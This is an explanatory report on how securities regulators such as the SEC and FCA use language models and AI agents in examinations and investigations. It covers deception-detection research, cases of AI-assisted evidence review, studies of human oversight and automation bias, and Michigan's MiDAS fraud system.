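In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) tested whether the words spoken on earnings calls improve predictions based on public information. They compared 109 calls that preceded restatements with 218 calls by similar companies. A model that read the transcripts scored 62.8 percent on a similar measure, while one that used only public information, such as company size, losses and notices of late filing, scored 65.1 percent. Combining the two brought no detectable improvement, but the sample was too small to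 rule out a useful gain.

A large language model scored slightly higher, at 66.5 percent, on transcripts with the names removed. But it could identify the company from 66 percent of those transcripts, and it scored 65.1 percent when given only the company's name and the date. Its developers released it in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data could have included the outcomes. A regulator testing such a tool on old cases could easily mistake recall of the outcomes for an ability to detect misreporting.

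Chen and Zhang's *Lie to me* (2026) reports much better results with sound. It uses recordings of 1,039 calls, 212 of which were followed within about two years by a notice that the company would file a report late. A model that analysed the audio scored about 90 percent on the same kind of ranking measure. A language model's checklist of evasive answers scored only 55 percent, and call length alone scored 71 percent.

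The model predicted late filing, though, and a company can file late without anybody lying. When Chen and Zhang swapped the recordings between calls, performance fell to chance, so the useful information was in each particular recording. That information could have been hesitation under pressure, but it could also have been the quality of the phone line or clues about the kind of company. If the result holds up on new calls, the model's predictions would be a good way to choose whose accounts to review, but not a good reason to disbelieve a particular answer.

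### Asking language models who is lying

Other researchers have asked language models whether a person is lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. The model played more than 19,000 simulated judges, according to Michigan State University (2025). It did best on statements about people's feelings towards friends, where it was right 57.7 percent of the time and tended to judge statements true.

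The same model classified more than three-quarters of interviewees suspected of cheating as lying. According to the preprint, it did worse than chance on these interviews, which human judges get right over 70 percent of the time. When the proportion of liars was realistic, its accuracy fell to 15.9 percent, presumably because most people were honest and it still classified them as lying. A regulator that tested such a model only on casual conversation would not know how it would perform on someone denying misconduct under oath.

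The instructions given to a language model can change its results just as much. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave language models written theories of deception. Their overall accuracy was 54.6 percent, almost identical to the human average. The share of statements the models judged truthful ranged from 32 to 88 percent, depending on the theory.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that larger models were not notably more accurate, at least among those available at the time, though better models may still improve on these figures. The main difficulty may be that honest and dishonest people use nearly the same words, which would give a more capable model little additional evidence to use.

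Liars can also adapt to lie detectors. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) examined attempts to rewrite statements so that a lie detector would misjudge them. It suggests that making a lie look true is easier than making a true statement look false, because judges tend to believe people by default and the writer only has to remove whatever might raise suspicion. A language model made larger changes than human writers did, which made it more likely to remove those cues. An executive who expected a regulator to check a written answer for deception could have a language model revise it first.

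### Why average accuracy does not settle one person's case

Even a much more accurate tool could be badly wrong about a particular witness. Suppose a voice tool clears 80 percent of honest speakers but always flags the other 20 percent, who naturally speak hesitantly. If an honest manager from the hesitant group answers 20 questions, the tool will flag every answer.

An analyst who treated each flag as an independent 20 percent error would calculate that an honest person had about a 1 in 95 trillion chance of producing that record. The real chance is 1 in 5, and asking more questions doesn't help, because the tool makes the same mistake each time. The share of liars among the people questioned matters too, as it does with flagged accounts.

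Comparing the manager's speech in the interview with recordings of his ordinary speech would remove some of this error. But even an honest person may speak differently when an SEC lawyer questions him, so an investigator would need recordings of similar interviews in which the manager was known to be telling the truth.

### Comparing statements with records

Checking what people claim is a more promising use of software than scoring how deceptive they sound. Software can search testimony, emails and account records for statements about the same event, then show conflicting statements side by side, with their sources. An investigator can open the documents and see whether the conflict is real, but can't check a deception score that way.

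Some of the contradictions in the Madoff case were already in the SEC's files. The examiners testified that the official who received a reply showing no activity in Madoff's account did not share it with them. Software that matched Madoff's claims with incoming records could have alerted them. It could also have listed the claims nobody had verified, starting with the claim that the shares existed.

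Statements and records can conflict without anyone lying, because people misremember dates and two records of the same trade may use different time zones. Agreement can be misleading too. If a fraudster prepares the account statements, the trade confirmations and the ledger, all three may match, but they don't corroborate one another. In 1992 staff had records that were supposed to come from DTC, but they had received them from Madoff. A tool that checks consistency therefore needs to track where each document came from, and at least one document should come from someone the suspect doesn't control.

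### Sorting tips

Regulators also have to judge whether tips are credible, often before speaking to anyone involved. After the Madoff investigation, Kotz was considering recommendations that would have the SEC record where each tip came from, whether staff acted on it, who made that decision, and why. Someone experienced in the subject would review a tip before staff rejected it. If a complaint seemed credible and compelling, staff would interview its source in depth. When an examination involved specific allegations of fraud, examiners would have to verify a sample of trades or balances with a third party.

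Software could help by grouping tips about the same firm. Whoever opened Markopolos's 2005 complaint would then also have seen his two earlier versions, the hedge fund manager's complaint and the emails from 2004. Software could also send a tip about options to someone who understands them, and pick out the claims that are quick to check.

Ranking tips by how credible they seem is riskier. Suppose the SEC had trained a model in early 2005 on its past decisions about which tips to pursue. The data would have included Markopolos's complaints from 2000 and 2001 as tips that staff had not pursued, so the model might well have given the third version a low score. As with examinations, reviewing a random sample of low-ranked tips would help expose such mistakes.

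Detail is a useful sign of credibility because it gives staff more to check, but a vague tip can be true. An anonymous informant told the SEC in October 2005 that Madoff might be running a sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale". The informant offered little proof but had withdrawn more than $5 million.

### Lie detectors under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts lie detectors in its "high-risk" category when law enforcement authorities use them. The same category covers tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. The Act doesn't ban these tools, but it sets requirements for accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight.

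The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat voice stress analysis and software that checks facial expressions or speech for signs of lying as similar to polygraphs. Software that transcribes an interview and flags changes in tone falls outside that group if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, but it might count as emotion recognition, which has its own rules.

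The draft distinguishes between finding evidence and evaluating it. Searching documents, translating them and building timelines are not high-risk under this heading, but assessing a witness's credibility by checking statements against each other and against verified facts is high-risk. A program that retrieves two emails about the same meeting would therefore be a search tool, but it would be high-risk if it also concluded from them that the witness was unreliable. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification.

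The draft gives police, prosecutors, probation services and prisons as examples of law enforcement authorities, but whether these rules apply to a securities regulator depends on its task, not its name. If an authority has both administrative and criminal powers, the rules cover only the tools it intends to use for criminal law enforcement. They would not cover a routine examination of an investment firm, but they would probably cover a regulator with power to investigate criminal insider dealing if it used such a tool for that purpose.

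Civil penalties for market abuse, like the Belgian regulator's fines in the Spector case, are harder to classify. The draft excludes administrative offences, but courts can consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the country's own classification. A regulator's proceedings might therefore count as criminal if it imposes very large fines. The SEC and the FCA are outside the EU, and the Act doesn't ordinarily govern their domestic investigations.

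An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for this category, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission issued its guidelines as a draft for comment, so the final version may change some of these distinctions.

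## Language models and AI agents in examinations and investigations

Much of what regulators collect is ordinary text, which software must be able to read before it can compare people's statements with records. The SEC receives over 4,500 filings a day, according to Gerig's slides on the agency's data. Regulators have started using language models to read some of this text. They are also considering AI agents that could work through a whole case file and report what they find.

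### What the SEC has in use

Valerie Szczepanik (2025) reported in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* that SEC staff had access to several language models in secure internal systems by September 2025. Szczepanik, a former enforcement official, runs the agency's AI programme, and the SEC (2025) announced in August 2025 that she would lead a task force to speed it up. When she wrote the plan a month later, she was still drafting an agency-wide framework for managing AI's risks, but staff had guidance and training on particular aspects of AI use.

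Outside companies own many of the AI products, so the SEC may be unable to see the code or the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. If a company updates its model, the same question about the same emails could produce a different answer. Staff who may have to explain how they found a document should save the question, the answer, the model's version and the list of files it searched. They are unlikely to have to defend the model in court if the document itself proves the point.

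The SEC has also published an inventory of its uses of AI in 2025. One entry, cited in Gerig's slides, covers software that helps staff review and summarise the letters people send the agency about proposed rules. Mistakes in this work matter less than in an investigation, partly because the letters are public and their writers can point out errors.

The inventory may reveal much less about enforcement. Szczepanik planned to ask each division which AI uses the agency should leave out of the public version, and to check with the SEC's lawyers whether the law allowed those omissions. A regulator has good reasons not to tell insider traders how it searches for them, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tools work.

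SEC staff are also building a "semantic layer", which describes the agency's data in terms that AI tools can use. A trading database might have one column for the date of a trade and another for the date the buyer paid. If nothing explains the difference, a model asked who bought before an announcement could search the wrong column and return the wrong names without any warning.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described wider aims in a speech on March 4, 2026. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, the task force's mandate includes tools to assess which firms to examine, detect fraud and rule violations, review companies' disclosures faster, respond to public comments and evaluate risks to the whole market. Staff may not be using these tools yet. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, Atkins (2026) recalled that Roberta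 Karmel, an SEC commissioner in the 1970s, had complained that the agency lacked technology that the financial industry already had.

Atkins set almost the same limits as Bauguess had in 2017. Bauguess had said that people must be involved at all stages of risk assessment, and Atkins called their involvement "imperative, at every stage". Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that algorithmic detection "should not and cannot supplant the considered judgment of our commissioners and staff" or be the sole basis of an enforcement action.

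Those limits apply to software that predicts who has broken the law, but not to software that selects which evidence people see. Staff could comply with Atkins's rule by basing a case entirely on genuine emails, even if an agent had chosen those emails and left out the ones that helped the defendant.

The agency's web page on its AI programme, SEC (2024), now calls AI "super intelligence", though the new name doesn't mean the tools have become more capable. Szczepanik has become the chief super intelligence officer.

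### What the FCA and other regulators plan

The FCA has said more about agents, but mostly about the future. Its most definite commitment, in its 2026/27 work programme, is to use generative AI to review documents and support supervision, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. The FCA also wants to get better at sorting the information that firms send it, as PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports.

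The FCA's plans for market monitoring are less advanced. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, said in June that the agency was "exploring" agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). He put the agency's data at a billion rows a day.

An AI agent acting as a first responder might collect the news stories, company announcements and past trades that an analyst would need for each new alert. If that takes an analyst half an hour and there are 100 alerts a day, the agent could save up to 50 hours a day. The analyst would still decide what to do with each alert and could look further if the material seemed incomplete. But if the agent could also close alerts, staff would not notice the ones it closed wrongly unless they regularly reopened a random sample of closed alerts.

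In October 2026 the FCA announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" that would automate more of its supervision and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. That month the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer also gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026).

Rathi was more specific about casework in a draft speech for October 22. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), he suggested, without giving a timetable, that agents could review cases, combine firms' regulatory returns with other intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff. Human specialists would still judge whether AI had been manipulating a market or whether something threatened the wider financial system.

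Looking for gaps in an investigation seems a good job for an agent, because people can check the result quickly. If an agent reports that nobody has asked the bank to confirm a balance, an investigator can look in the file and send the request. SEC staff drafted but never sent two requests to outsiders that could have exposed Madoff, and an agent could have pointed out that they were unsent. A false alarm would have taken staff a few minutes to check.

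The Mills Review, an FCA report on AI in retail finance, proposed "supervisory agents" to speed up regulatory processes. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that under this model the FCA would use AI tools in authorisation, supervision and enforcement, while human supervisors would "retain responsibility for judgement and decision-making". The tools might also find patterns across many firms that are not visible in any single firm.

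If Parliament passes the necessary legislation, the FCA will begin checking in late 2028 whether about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company service businesses comply with money laundering rules. About two dozen professional bodies now share that work. PYMNTS argues that the FCA's staff could not handle the extra work alone and would need software to read filings and identify the riskiest businesses.

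Elsewhere, some regulators are already using AI. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported in December that agencies were using it to monitor exposures and communication. An exposure is the amount a firm could lose if, for example, a price fell or a borrower defaulted. Staff can recalculate it from the firm's positions, so errors are fairly easy to find. Checking whether software has interpreted a message between two traders correctly is much harder.

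### How far Bauguess's forecast has come true

In 2017, Bauguess expected that software would one day combine data, assess whether someone might have broken securities law, write a detailed report explaining its reasons, and send it to examination or enforcement staff. He called higher-level reasoning by machines "an elusive hope". He said computers at the time were "not even close" to conducting examinations on their own, and algorithms could not prepare a referral to enforcement.

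AI agents can now search a set of records, apply a rule to what they find, and write a report that cites the documents. Combining the data may be harder than writing the report, because the same person can appear under different names in trading records, emails and company filings.

The report's usefulness depends on the rule at issue. An agent could draft almost the whole case against an executive who reported a trade late. In an insider trading case, it could list phone calls but might have no record of what anyone said on them.

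Regulators have changed more slowly than the technology. Neither Szczepanik's plan nor Atkins's list of aims describes a system that does everything Bauguess expected. Rathi's idea of agents that review cases comes closest, but it was still only an idea in October 2026. Both agencies still want people to evaluate the results, as Bauguess expected.

### What people need to check

Three consultants writing for Bloomberg Government recommended that the SEC use traditional machine learning for trading data and language models for unstructured records. Work with unstructured records in an examination or investigation includes the five tasks below. The errors described below are hypothetical.

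| Task | Possible error | What a person should check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading filings and messages | The software skips a scanned attachment | Which files it could not read, and the full conversation around each message it selected |
| Summarising records | It writes that a manager "approved" a valuation she only received | The original wording behind every statement that matters to the case |
| Building a timeline | It relies on the date typed on a memo that someone backdated | What each date records, and whether another source confirms it |
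| Comparing a firm's answers with its data | It reports a contradiction between 38 clients and 40 accounts, although two clients have two accounts each | Whether both figures use the same definitions and cover the same period |
| Drafting requests and reports | It asks for five years of records from a firm that opened two years ago | Every fact and legal reference, and whether staff need each item |

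Errors in summaries are especially dangerous when a case depends on someone's state of mind. A manager who received a valuation may never have opened it, so a summary that wrongly changes "received" to "approved" could supply most of the evidence against her.

Comparing answers with data can give investigators useful questions to ask. At Fulton Financial, for example, software with access to the right records could have detected that the valuation described as too late to use had arrived in time. Investigators would still have had to find out whether there was an honest reason for leaving it out.

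Language models can help with tips in a similar way. In an early experiment, the SEC used topic modelling to group tips by theme so that staff could sort them faster. A language model can also extract the alleged conduct, the people involved and the dates from a tip, which gives staff specific claims to check.

Drafting with AI can save the regulator time but create more work for firms. A commentator quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *AI Is Reshaping Advisor Exams* (2026) warned of "investigative slop", meaning subpoenas and inquiries that are easy to generate with AI but sloppy. This was a prediction, but AI does reduce the incentive to leave out less useful requests. A lawyer who has to write 60 document requests will probably drop the least useful ones, while a model can produce all 60 in a minute, and the firm then has to search for everything requested.

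Firms are using AI too. ThinkAdvisor describes a business that analyses 25 years of enforcement data, along with speeches and guidance from 300 regulators, to help advisers predict what examiners will ask about. Because a well-prepared answer may reflect good software rather than honesty, it is more important for examiners to compare answers with bank records and client accounts.

Even a low error rate can be a problem in a long document. Suppose an agent builds a timeline with 200 entries, each of which has a 99 percent chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The probability of at least one error is:

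$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If an AI agent compiles 200 entries with an error rate of 1 percent, two will be wrong on average. If exactly two are wrong and a supervisor checks 20 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one error is only about 19 percent. A better approach is to check every entry that the allegation depends on and use random checks to estimate the error rate in the rest.

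### When an agent leaves out the innocent explanation

A timeline can mislead even when every entry is correct. Suppose SEC investigators suspect a fund manager sold a drug company's shares because she knew a clinical trial had failed. They give an agent her firm's trading records, phone logs and 60,000 emails, and ask it to assemble the evidence. The table shows what happened and which events the agent included in its timeline.

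| Date | Event | In the agent's file? |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | A pension scheme asks to withdraw $25 million from the $125 million fund | No |
| May 8 | The manager talks for 22 minutes with the drug company's finance chief, a former colleague | Yes |
| May 11 | Her operations team tells her to sell 20 percent of every holding to raise the cash | No |
| May 12 | She sells 40,000 of the drug company's shares at $30 | Yes |
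| May 12 | She sells 20 percent of each of the fund's 34 other holdings | No |
| May 14 | The company announces that the trial failed, and its shares fall to $18 | Yes |

The agent's file looks damaging to the manager, who spoke to an insider, sold four days later, and avoided a loss of $480,000. But the agent searched for the drug company's name and stock symbol, so it would have missed the withdrawal request and the instruction to sell, which contain neither. The withdrawal request was also a scanned image without searchable text.

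Links to the original sources could expose the omission. If the entry for the sale links to the broker's order record, an investigator who opens it may see that the manager sent 35 sell orders together. A link to the agent's own summary of the sale would not show that. The link for the phone call would confirm that the call took place but wouldn't help the investigator notice the missing withdrawal.

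The investigators should also search for evidence against their theory. They could ask why an innocent manager might have sold that day and look for client withdrawals, risk limits, tax bills and earlier plans to sell. The search should cover the operations team's emails and use terms such as "redemption", the industry's word for a withdrawal. This search would probably find the instruction of May 11. The agent should list the files it could not read, which would include the scanned request.

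A second agent could do this search, preferably without seeing the first one's conclusions. But if both agents use the same searchable copy of the files, neither can read the scan, so their agreement will be weak evidence that nothing is missing.

The quickest check might be to open the trading record for May 12 without filtering it for the drug company. It would show the other 34 sales and the 160,000 drug company shares that the manager kept. Someone who knew about the failed trial would have had a strong reason to sell those shares too, and keeping them cost the fund $1.92 million.

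The finance chief may still have tipped her off about the trial, and she may have kept most of the shares to avoid suspicion. But the timing of the sale now has an ordinary explanation, so the investigators would need much better evidence of what the two discussed.

The manager would probably have mentioned the withdrawal as soon as anyone asked about the sale. But investigators sometimes have good reasons not to alert a suspect, and evidence that helps a defendant may be in records she has never seen, such as another firm's emails. If the SEC later opens parts of its file to her lawyers, they will need to be able to search the original records. If they see only the documents the agent selected, they may miss the same evidence the investigators missed.

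Staff can estimate how much relevant material an agent leaves out by reading a random sample of what it rejected. Suppose the agent selected 400 of 60,000 emails, and a reviewer reads 300 of the rest, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. If 1 percent of the rejected emails were relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5 percent. The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1 percent.

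That could still leave hundreds of relevant emails unread, since 1 percent of 59,600 is 596. If only one of the rejected emails contains the instruction to sell, the chance that the sample includes it is about 0.5 percent. To find it, someone has to realize that a client withdrawal might explain the sale and search for one.

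## What makes human review more than a formality

Agencies usually answer worries about faulty software by promising that a person will review its output. That review can take three forms. Someone can approve each output before it takes effect, as when an analyst signs off every alert that goes to investigators. Someone can watch the software act and step in if needed, which is how staff would work with the FCA's proposed agents if those agents could close alerts themselves. Or someone can decide afresh from the evidence, as the UK's Upper Tribunal does.

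In each arrangement, the reviewer needs enough time, information, skill and authority to disagree with the software.

| Reviewer's role | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each output | Enough to check every case | The records behind the flag as well as the tool's summary | Knowing what innocent cases look like | Disagreeing must be as easy as agreeing |
| May step in | Enough to act before any harm occurs | A warning that something is wrong | Regular practice on real cases | Power to stop the tool and reverse what it did |
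| Decides afresh | Often days or months | The full file, including what the tool left out | Weighing evidence and questioning witnesses | Power to reach any result the law allows |

The easiest thing to check is whether reviewers have enough time. If reviewing an alert properly takes half an hour, an analyst can review 16 in an eight-hour day. An analyst who must approve 100 has less than five minutes for each and can do little more than read the software's summary. But time and authority don't guarantee a good review. The SEC staff who questioned Bernard Madoff had the authority to demand records, but they still accepted his answers.

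Software also introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may act on a wrong flag or overlook suspicious activity because the software did not flag it. Overlooking suspicious activity is harder to discover because the people who benefit have no reason to complain. Reviewers can also ignore good advice because they distrust software.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

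Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some emphasise that staff can overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

These oversight rules all assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence is mostly against this. If he is right, an oversight rule can do harm by making an unreliable tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can then blame the employee who approved the output. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is especially weak, since an agency might satisfy it by having someone click a button. In 2025 Green added that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule"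 with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

In *The Automated State* (2024), David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the study of the SEC's tools described earlier, is sceptical of demands for heavy new regulation. He points out that automation corrects errors as well as causing them, and that extra procedures can weaken a government that already struggles to act. Another possible reply to Green, which has some experimental support, is that people review software badly because agencies and researchers have given them badly designed jobs.

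### When people make a good tool worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. One team in the review ran the same experiment on different tasks, with these accuracy rates:

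| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would get 270 wrong, and people working with the AI would get 310 wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the software. But the people judging birds knew enough to overrule the AI mostly when it was wrong.

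In more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply most directly to reviewers who approve outputs one by one. Performance losses were typical when people had to choose between fixed options, as an analyst does when deciding whether to close an alert. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference.

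The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has improved enormously since then and probably now outperforms people on more tasks, including some that regulators do. In the experiments, human review tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where AI outperformed people. A regulator may still need a person to decide because the law gives that power to a person, but it shouldn't assume that the person makes the result more accurate.

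Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and came to a more hopeful view. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

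When participants received both explanations and feedback on the right answers, people working with AI tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone by about 0.3 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. When participants received explanations without that feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by about the same amount. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never learns it was wrong. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so some other difference between the studies could explain the results.

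Regulators would struggle to provide this kind of feedback. An analyst who closes an alert rarely learns whether the trader was guilty, and one who sends it on may wait years for a result. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Practice on old cases would provide faster feedback, but it would teach analysts mainly about the kinds of misconduct the regulator already knows how to catch.

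Evidence about officials is thinner. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary.

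The US Social Security Administration uses software called Insight to check draft decisions on disability benefits for errors. The agency's internal studies found that employees who used Insight caught more errors and worked faster. But *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) points out that employees chose whether to use it, so those who did may already have been better at the job.

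### Michigan's automatic fraud accusations

Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud shows what can happen when nobody has a real chance to disagree. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to accuse people of benefit fraud. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules that the agency had written.

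When an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. By default, it found that anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, had committed intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the person also said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to determine intent. It then issued the fraud notices, demanded repayment plus a penalty, and could take tax refunds and wages.

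An examiner opened a fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits ended. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. Cahoo, who admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, said she never knew about the questionnaire. She did not answer it, and a year later the agency decided on that basis that she had committed fraud. It demanded $34,475, made up of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty four times as large.

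The agency's witness said that examiners had been involved in the decision about Cahoo. Even if they were, it would have made little difference, because staff used the same rules as the software, and those rules required a finding of fraud when someone failed to reply.

The agency later rechecked its accusations, and by January 2017 it had found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). These figures are the source of the widely quoted 93 percent error rate, which Associated Press (2017) reported as applying to cases that the computer had handled alone. The rate is the share of accusations in that group that were wrong, not the share of honest claimants whom MiDAS accused.

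The agency then reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Halfway through, it had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have helped lower the rate, or they may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely, but nearly half of those reviewed were still wrong.

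In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 every week and hid the income while claiming. An examiner who saw only the average would probably agree with the computer. To catch the mistake, the examiner would need to see what she earned each week.

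Michigan's finished review of unemployment fraud cases covered 62,784 cases against 49,910 people, none of whom had sought an appeal, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The state reversed 70 percent of the cases, according to Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Many people did not learn of the accusation until the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed, so the right to appeal was a poor substitute for checking the accusations first.

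In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). By then, some claimants had lost homes or gone bankrupt. The state acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*).

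A consulting firm, CSG, had suggested a different design, in which the system would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, while one who agreed could just finish the case. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Busy examiners would therefore have had good reasons to agree with the computer.

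Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. An examiner who mechanically applied the old rules might still satisfy this ban, which makes it the kind of rule Green criticises.

Engstrom thinks critics of government AI rely too much on MiDAS, which was crude and is now more than a decade old. The SEC also can't take an adviser's money just because an AI tool flagged the adviser. But an investigation is expensive for the people investigated even if it clears them, so the choice of whom to investigate also deserves a real review.

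### When a score becomes the decision

In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the European Court of Justice considered whether a score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her loan application. The EU's data protection law generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

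The court held that calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the bureau would say it hadn't made a decision and the bank wouldn't know the method. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) similarly defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Federal agencies must apply minimum safeguards to such systems, including testing before use, unless they grant a waiver.

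Both tests depend on how much the decision relies on the output, so a signature at the end doesn't by itself show that human review was more than a formality. If a regulator's model lists 100 advisers to examine each year and staff always examine all of them, the score clearly determines who gets examined. It is less clear whether an examination has a significant enough effect to make the model "high-impact". The model would much more clearly qualify if its score determined who lost a licence.

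The SEC's September 2025 compliance plan left most of this work for later. According to Szczepanik, the agency had a form for each division to describe its uses of AI and answer questions about whether they were high-impact. She planned to review the forms, consult the agency's lawyers and develop criteria for governing the high-impact uses. Divisions would certify each year that their lists of AI uses were complete.

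The SEC had set up a governance group but had no criteria of its own for waiving safeguards. It planned to develop a process for confirming that safeguards were in place and to decide who would be responsible for them. It also planned to check whether its existing controls could keep a non-compliant system out of use, and whether it could shut one down. The SEC did not say in its plan whether the adviser risk scores or the trading tools were high-impact.

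### What the Administrative Conference recommends

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, gives more specific advice about enforcement in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (Recommendation 2024-5, 2024). Agencies don't have to follow the recommendation.

It recommends that anyone who uses a tool's output to make enforcement decisions be trained in what the tool can and can't do, and know how to assess an output before relying on it. For a model like the one Farizo tested, that training could start with the fact that about 19 out of 20 flags were wrong, since someone who believed that most were right would read an adviser's file very differently.

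ACUS says an agency that notifies someone of an action in an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution should specify whether an algorithmic tool "provided a meaningful basis" for the action. A letter announcing an examination might say that a risk model had helped to select the firm. The recommendation applies only when the agency is already sending a notice, so it wouldn't require investigators to warn a suspected insider trader. It doesn't define "meaningful", so an agency could decide that a tool that only moved a firm up a list didn't qualify.

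Knowing that a tool was involved is also less useful than knowing the reason for the accusation. The Michigan notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had lied. Disclosing that MiDAS had made the decision would not have supplied that reason.

Agencies should tell the public on their websites which tools they meaningfully use to find violations, and describe the sources and nature of the data. They should also have an effective process for responding to complaints about a tool or its results, or for taking corrective action. ACUS doesn't specify who would hear a complaint or whether that person could stop an investigation. If complaints went to the staff who had chosen to rely on the tool, few would probably succeed.

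### Disclosure and gaming

Regulators worry that disclosing details of their tools will help firms avoid detection. Engstrom and Ho expect large firms to be better at this than small ones. A major investment bank employs people with the quantitative training to work out what the SEC's tools flag, and it could then adjust its behaviour or filings. A small adviser couldn't, so these efforts to avoid detection might shift the SEC's attention towards small firms regardless of who was breaking the law.

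The courts offer little help to a firm that wants to know why the SEC wrongly singled it out, because American law has long protected many enforcement choices from judicial review. Engstrom argues that much of the secrecy around government algorithms is therefore a deliberate legal choice and would exist even if the software were easy to understand.

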